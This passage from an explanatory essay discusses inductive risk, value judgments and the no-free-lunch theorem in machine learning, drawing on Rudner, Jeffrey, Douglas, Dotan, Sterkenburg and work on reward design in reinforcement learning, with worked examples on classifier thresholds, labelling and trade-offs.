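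2. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
4. Scientists therefore make ethical judgments as part of their job.

Rudner compares a drug that might contain a lethal dose of poison with a batch of belt buckles that might be defective. Most people would want much better evidence about the drug. He makes the same point about significance levels in statistics. At a level of 5%, a test of a chemical that does nothing will still show an effect about one time in 20. According to a textbook he quotes, the usual levels became established "without any rigid theoretical justification", so they are defaults too.

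He argues that accepting a hypothesis involves a judgment about the consequences of error, even when the scientist does not consciously think about them. He wants scientists to state these judgments openly, because otherwise they will make them haphazardly.

Carl Hempel named the problem inductive risk in 1965. Rudner's argument is hard to reject for a classifier that outputs only yes or no, because any threshold implies a weight for each kind of error.

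### Reporting a probability instead

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require value judgments, and concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. Suppose a laboratory tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. A doctor wants to give the vaccine to children, and a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys. The same evidence might be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children, so a scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe may mislead one of them. If the scientist applied the stricter standard to both, the vet would throw away vaccine that was good enough for her purpose. Jeffrey suggested that the scientist should tell both of them the probability that the batch is safe and let each decide.

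Many classifiers already produce probabilities, so engineers can follow this advice. *Values in Machine Learning* (Sterkenburg, 2025) discusses an example from Gabbrielle Johnson's *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* about a program that recognises human shapes. People would tolerate more mistakes if the program turned on an office light than if it helped a car avoid collisions. Suppose it gives a 20% chance that a shape is a person. The delivery robot should stop, because its threshold is about 9%, but an office where both kinds of mistake are equally annoying should leave the light off.

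Rudner had already considered this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 20% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 20%. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, though he counted the objection among the most serious difficulties for his view. He also acknowledged that his view looks little like ordinary science. Physics textbooks, for example, present Maxwell's equations as laws, without giving their probability.

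Someone eventually has to decide whether a classifier's probabilities are good enough to use. Suppose a hospital checks 1,000 patients to whom a model gave a 3% chance of pneumonia, and 38 have it rather than the expected 30. Luck alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six, so the true rate could be 3% or closer to 4%. If the hospital treats everyone whose risk is above 3.5%, that difference determines whether these patients get treatment. How many more patients the hospital should check before using the model depends on how much harm a wrong treatment decision would do. Rudner's argument therefore applies to the decision to accept the model, even if the model outputs only probabilities.

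Jeffrey could reply that the engineers should give the hospital the counts and let it decide whether to trust the model. That is a good answer if the hospital has the time and expertise to examine them. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, grants that critics were right about Rudner's argument but defends Rudner's conclusion on more practical grounds, including the form in which scientists have to communicate their results. For example, if a classifier's screen has room only for "low", "medium" and "high" risk, whoever decides that 3% counts as "low" makes part of the doctor's decision.

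### Borderline cases and small samples

Douglas (2000) argues in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that scientists risk error throughout their research, often where the people who use the results cannot see the risk. One of her examples is a 1978 study in which researchers at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, for two years. Pathologists examined slides of the female rats' livers for tumours. Others examined the same slides in 1980 and 1990 and got different numbers. In 1990, seven pathologists disagreed about some slides and decided by majority vote.

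A pathologist who calls every borderline slide healthy makes dioxins look safer, which may lead to regulation that is too weak, while one who calls them all cancerous may cause companies unnecessary expense. Researchers often prevent bias by hiding which animals received which dose, but that could not fully prevent it here because the higher doses visibly damaged the liver.

Labels for a classifier raise the same problem. Suppose radiologists label 1,000 chest X-rays, of which 20 clearly show pneumonia and another 20 are borderline. A model trained on these X-rays learns a pneumonia rate of 2% if they label the borderline cases healthy, and 4% if they label them pneumonia. Either model can be perfectly calibrated against its own labels. A hospital that sees only the final probability cannot correct for the radiologists' choice by moving its threshold, because it does not know which patients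 the choice affected.

Engineers can reduce this problem by recording the disagreement. If four of seven pathologists see a tumour, the label could be 57% instead of "tumour". This at least preserves their disagreement for later users of the data, although 57% is not necessarily the probability of a tumour, because all seven may tend to make the same mistake.

Researchers also have to make a judgment when samples are small. The rat study had 50 female rats at each dose. If a low dose gave cancer to an extra 1% of rats, that would be half a rat per group on average, too few to detect. Some scientists concluded that low doses were harmless, while others thought the study was too small to tell. A larger study would reduce both kinds of error, but Douglas cites a cost of about $3 million for a two-year study of only 200 rats. Similarly, a camera that misses one wheelchair user in 100 has about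 a 61% chance of passing a test on 50 photographs of wheelchair users with no misses.

### The case for keeping values out

Defenders of a value-free ideal think that ethical and political values should not influence how scientists reason from evidence. Their best point is that wanting something to be true is not evidence for it. Douglas, following Hempel, agrees that values cannot make a claim more likely to be true, but she thinks they should affect how much evidence scientists demand.

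Keeping caution out of estimates also has a practical benefit. Suppose the engineers who build a robot's camera double every estimated collision risk to be safe. The controller team doesn't know this and doubles the estimates again. A risk of 1% becomes 4%, and the robot may stop so often that it is useless. If the camera team had reported its unadjusted estimate, the controller team could have added the right amount of caution once.

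Engineers may also have no right to decide how much risk other people should accept. The philosopher Ernan McMullin argued that people who apply science, not scientists who develop theories, should consider the consequences of error. Douglas replies that scientists have too much influence over public decisions to ignore the foreseeable results of their mistakes. Public officials also never see many of the choices that scientists make during their research.

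The dispute has continued in risk assessment, where Brian MacGillivray defended the value-free ideal in 2019. In *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* (2019), Hicks, Magnus and Wright concede that his criticisms defeat some versions of the argument from inductive risk, but maintain that research involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve.

The value-free ideal is probably most useful as advice about individual steps. Engineers should make estimates as accurate as they can and weigh the consequences of errors separately, where others can see and change the weights. They can do this by adjusting a model's predictions after training. The advice is much less helpful for deciding how to label a borderline X-ray or when to stop testing, because those decisions come before any estimate exists.

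### The no-free-lunch theorem

Rudner and Douglas base their arguments on the harm that mistakes can do. In *Theory Choice, Non-epistemic Values, and Machine Learning*, Dotan (2020) wants an argument that applies to any subject, including theories with no practical use. She bases it on the no-free-lunch theorem, a version of which David Wolpert published for supervised learning in 1996. According to the theorem, all learning algorithms have the same expected error on examples they did not see in training, averaged over every possible way of labelling those examples.

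Suppose a camera system has to classify three new photographs as "person" or "no person". There are 2³ = 8 possible ways to label them. A system that answers "person" every time gets all three right in one case, two right in three cases, one right in three cases and none right in one case. Its average is

(3 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 8 = 1.5

Any other set of answers has the same average, because half of the possible labellings agree with each answer. For *m* new photographs and any algorithm,

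(1/2ᵐ) × (the sum of its error rates over all 2ᵐ labellings) = 1/2

By this measure, engineers who always pick the model that did worst on their validation data do as well as those who always pick the one that did best.

Sterkenburg divides Dotan's argument into three steps. First, without assumptions about the problem, accuracy gives no reason to prefer one hypothesis over another. Second, other epistemic values, such as simplicity, need a justification that does not depend on accuracy. Third, Dotan considers non-epistemic values a natural way to fill the gap.

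A common objection is that real problems do not come from a uniform distribution over all possible labellings. Most of those labellings look like random noise. Giving them equal weight means treating each new label as a fair coin toss, whatever the earlier labels were. Under that assumption, even if nine of ten photographs of a street corner showed a person, the chance that the next one did would still be 50%.

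Another person might consider every overall share of photographs with people, from 0% to 100%, equally likely. Laplace's formula then gives the next photograph a probability of (9 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 83%. Both calculations make an assumption, but the first assumes that nobody can learn anything, which Sterkenburg calls question-begging.

This objection weakens the theorem but does not remove the underlying problem. A more modest result, which does not need the uniform average, is that for every learning algorithm there are some situations in which it will probably do badly. Engineers therefore still have to assume something about the situation they are in.

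### From assumptions to values

An assumption need not be a value judgment. An engineer may assume, for example, that a person looks much the same on the left of a photograph as on the right. This is an assumption about what images are like, and it could turn out to be false. She can build it into a convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors across the whole image. Yann LeCun and colleagues used an early such network in 1989 to read handwritten postcode digits on US mail.

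Sterkenburg's main reply to Dotan is that engineers can choose assumptions because they think the assumptions are true, which is an epistemic reason. A sceptic may ask how anyone can justify such assumptions. But appealing to values would not justify them either, since wanting people to look the same wherever they appear in a photograph does not mean that they do.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, add that the theorems treat algorithms as purely data-driven. Many standard algorithms also take a set of assumptions as an input. In a common method, an engineer supplies a list of candidate models, and the algorithm picks the one that makes the fewest errors on the training data. Statistical theory can then compare its choice with the best model on the list. If there are *K* candidates and *n* independent training examples, then with probability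 at least 1 − δ,

error of the chosen model − error of the best model ≤ 2√(ln(2*K*/δ) / (2*n*))

If an engineer picks the model with the fewest errors on 10,000 training examples from 1,000 candidates, its error rate on new cases is within about 4.6 percentage points of the best candidate's, with at least 95% probability (δ = 0.05). With a million examples, the limit is about 0.46 points. This holds for any source of data, provided that new cases come from the same source. It is a good technical reason to pick the model with the fewest training errors, but it doesn't guarantee that any candidate is good or establish which kinds of error matter most.

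Sterkenburg does not conclude that machine learning is free of other values. Engineers often choose assumptions that make a calculation feasible, and theorists often assume independent examples partly because it simplifies the mathematics. Dotan's argument is persuasive evidence that data alone cannot determine which model to choose. It is much weaker support for the claim that ethical or political values must settle the choice, because beliefs about the subject can often settle it.

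### Specifying a value and choosing between values

Engineers also have to make vague values measurable. Ratti calls this value specification and distinguishes it from value choice, the decision about which of several conflicting values to promote.

For example, a hospital that wants representative data for a medical classifier must specify whether the patients should match the local population by age, ethnicity or income, or whether the images should come from the mix of scanners the hospital uses. It may then have to choose between representativeness and data quality, because including records from a clinic in a poor area may make the data more representative but less complete.

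Technical reasoning can help with both, but usually more with specification. If the hospital wants the classifier to work on its own scanners, engineers can test which differences between scanners affect the results. If several definitions of representativeness lead to the same model, nobody has to choose between them. When quality and representativeness really conflict, tests can show how much accuracy each group of patients would gain or lose, but the hospital still has to decide which group's accuracy matters more.

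### Whether technical methods favour some moral theories

The methods engineers use can also make some goals easier to pursue than others. Ratti gives an example from cancer genomics, the study of genetic changes in tumours. Molecular biologists have traditionally wanted to explain the mechanism that causes a disease. The most accurate machine learning models can sort tumours into types very well but are often too complex to provide such explanations. Biologists who adopt these models may therefore start to put classification ahead of explanation, even if nobody has argued that it is the better goal.

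In 2020, the philosopher Iason Gabriel argued that the technical and moral sides of aligning AI with human values are connected, because the way engineers build a system can affect which moral principles they can build into it. For example, reinforcement learning maximizes total reward, which closely resembles utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that produces the most good overall. A theory based on duties or rights is harder to express as a total.

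Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, write that engineers commonly treat morality as one more goal to express in the reward function. They point out that "good" and "bad" come in degrees, while "right" and "wrong" do not. An action can be slightly better than another, but it is either permissible or it isn't. A reward is a number, so it naturally represents degrees of goodness.

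Suppose the delivery firm decides that its robot must never block a wheelchair ramp. If the engineers express this as a penalty of 1,000 points and each parcel earns 1 point, the robot scores higher by blocking a ramp whenever this lets it deliver more than 1,000 extra parcels. A larger penalty only raises the number of extra parcels needed. The engineers could instead forbid every action that blocks a ramp, which is closer to what the firm meant. But the robot cannot always detect ramps with certainty, so someone still has to decide how likely a ramp must be before the rule applies.

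Knoks and Slavkovik also discuss whether an agent responds to a situation for the right reasons. A person who donates to a medical charity because people are dying responds fittingly, while one who donates to look good does not. A reward based only on the donation would give both the same score. Reinforcement learning therefore makes some moral ideas much easier to implement than others, but ease of implementation is not evidence that an idea is correct. Engineers who choose reinforcement learning for convenience should check whether they would have chosen the same moral theory otherwise.

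### When one option is better by every measure

Some choices do not require a judgment about which values matter more. Suppose a new camera misses fewer pedestrians than the old one, causes fewer stops for shadows, uses less electricity and costs the same. Any formula that gives positive weight to these advantages will rank the new camera higher, so people at the firm do not have to agree on the weights. In experiments by Autor and colleagues, adjusting predictions after training came close to this kind of improvement without a tradeoff.

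Such clear winners become rarer as people consider more measures. If two options are equally likely to win on each of *k* independent measures, the chance that one of them wins on all of them is 1/2ᵏ⁻¹. That is 50% for two measures, about 6% for five and 0.2% for ten. An engineer who finds a clear winner should therefore ask whether she left out a measure. For example, if the new camera also stores pictures of everyone it sees, the firm still has to decide how much privacy matters.

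### When the answer follows from the end

Engineers can find the best value for many settings, but only once people have agreed on what they want. How bad a hospital considers it to miss a case of pneumonia determines the threshold its classifier should use. Once a delivery firm has agreed on how to score a day's work, engineers can choose the discount factor γ by testing.

People can sometimes agree on a decision while disagreeing about values. Suppose one doctor thinks a missed case is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and another thinks it is 99 times as bad. If a patient has a 30% chance of pneumonia, anyone who considers a miss at least 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as bad should report it, so both doctors would. For a patient with a 3% chance, the ratio is about 32, so only the second doctor would report it. The hospital can use this calculation to find the patients for whom the disagreement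 matters, and there may be very few.

Technical reasoning can also settle some conflicts between values. Many philosophers think that only non-epistemic values can settle how much accuracy to give up for a model that people can interpret. Oliver Buchholz disputes this for certain settings. For instance, a biologist who wants to understand a disease may have good reason to prefer a slightly less accurate model whose workings she can follow, because she can learn more from it.

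### When the options serve different ends

Other choices have no technical answer because each option is best for something different. An example is whether to filter primary school texts out of training data. Suppose that keeping them lowers a model's score on university exams by 1 point and raises its score on a children's reading test by 10. The tests use different scales, so the two changes can't be compared until someone decides how much a point on each test is worth. A developer who can afford only one model has to decide whom it is for.

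Engineers can still make the decision easier. They can measure what each group would lose, so that people don't argue about imaginary losses. They may also find another option, such as training on both kinds of text and then adapting a copy of the model for each purpose. If the copies do as well as two separate models and the developer can afford them, nobody has to give anything up. Otherwise, engineers can measure the remaining trade-off more precisely with further testing, but the results cannot determine whether the students or the children should come first.
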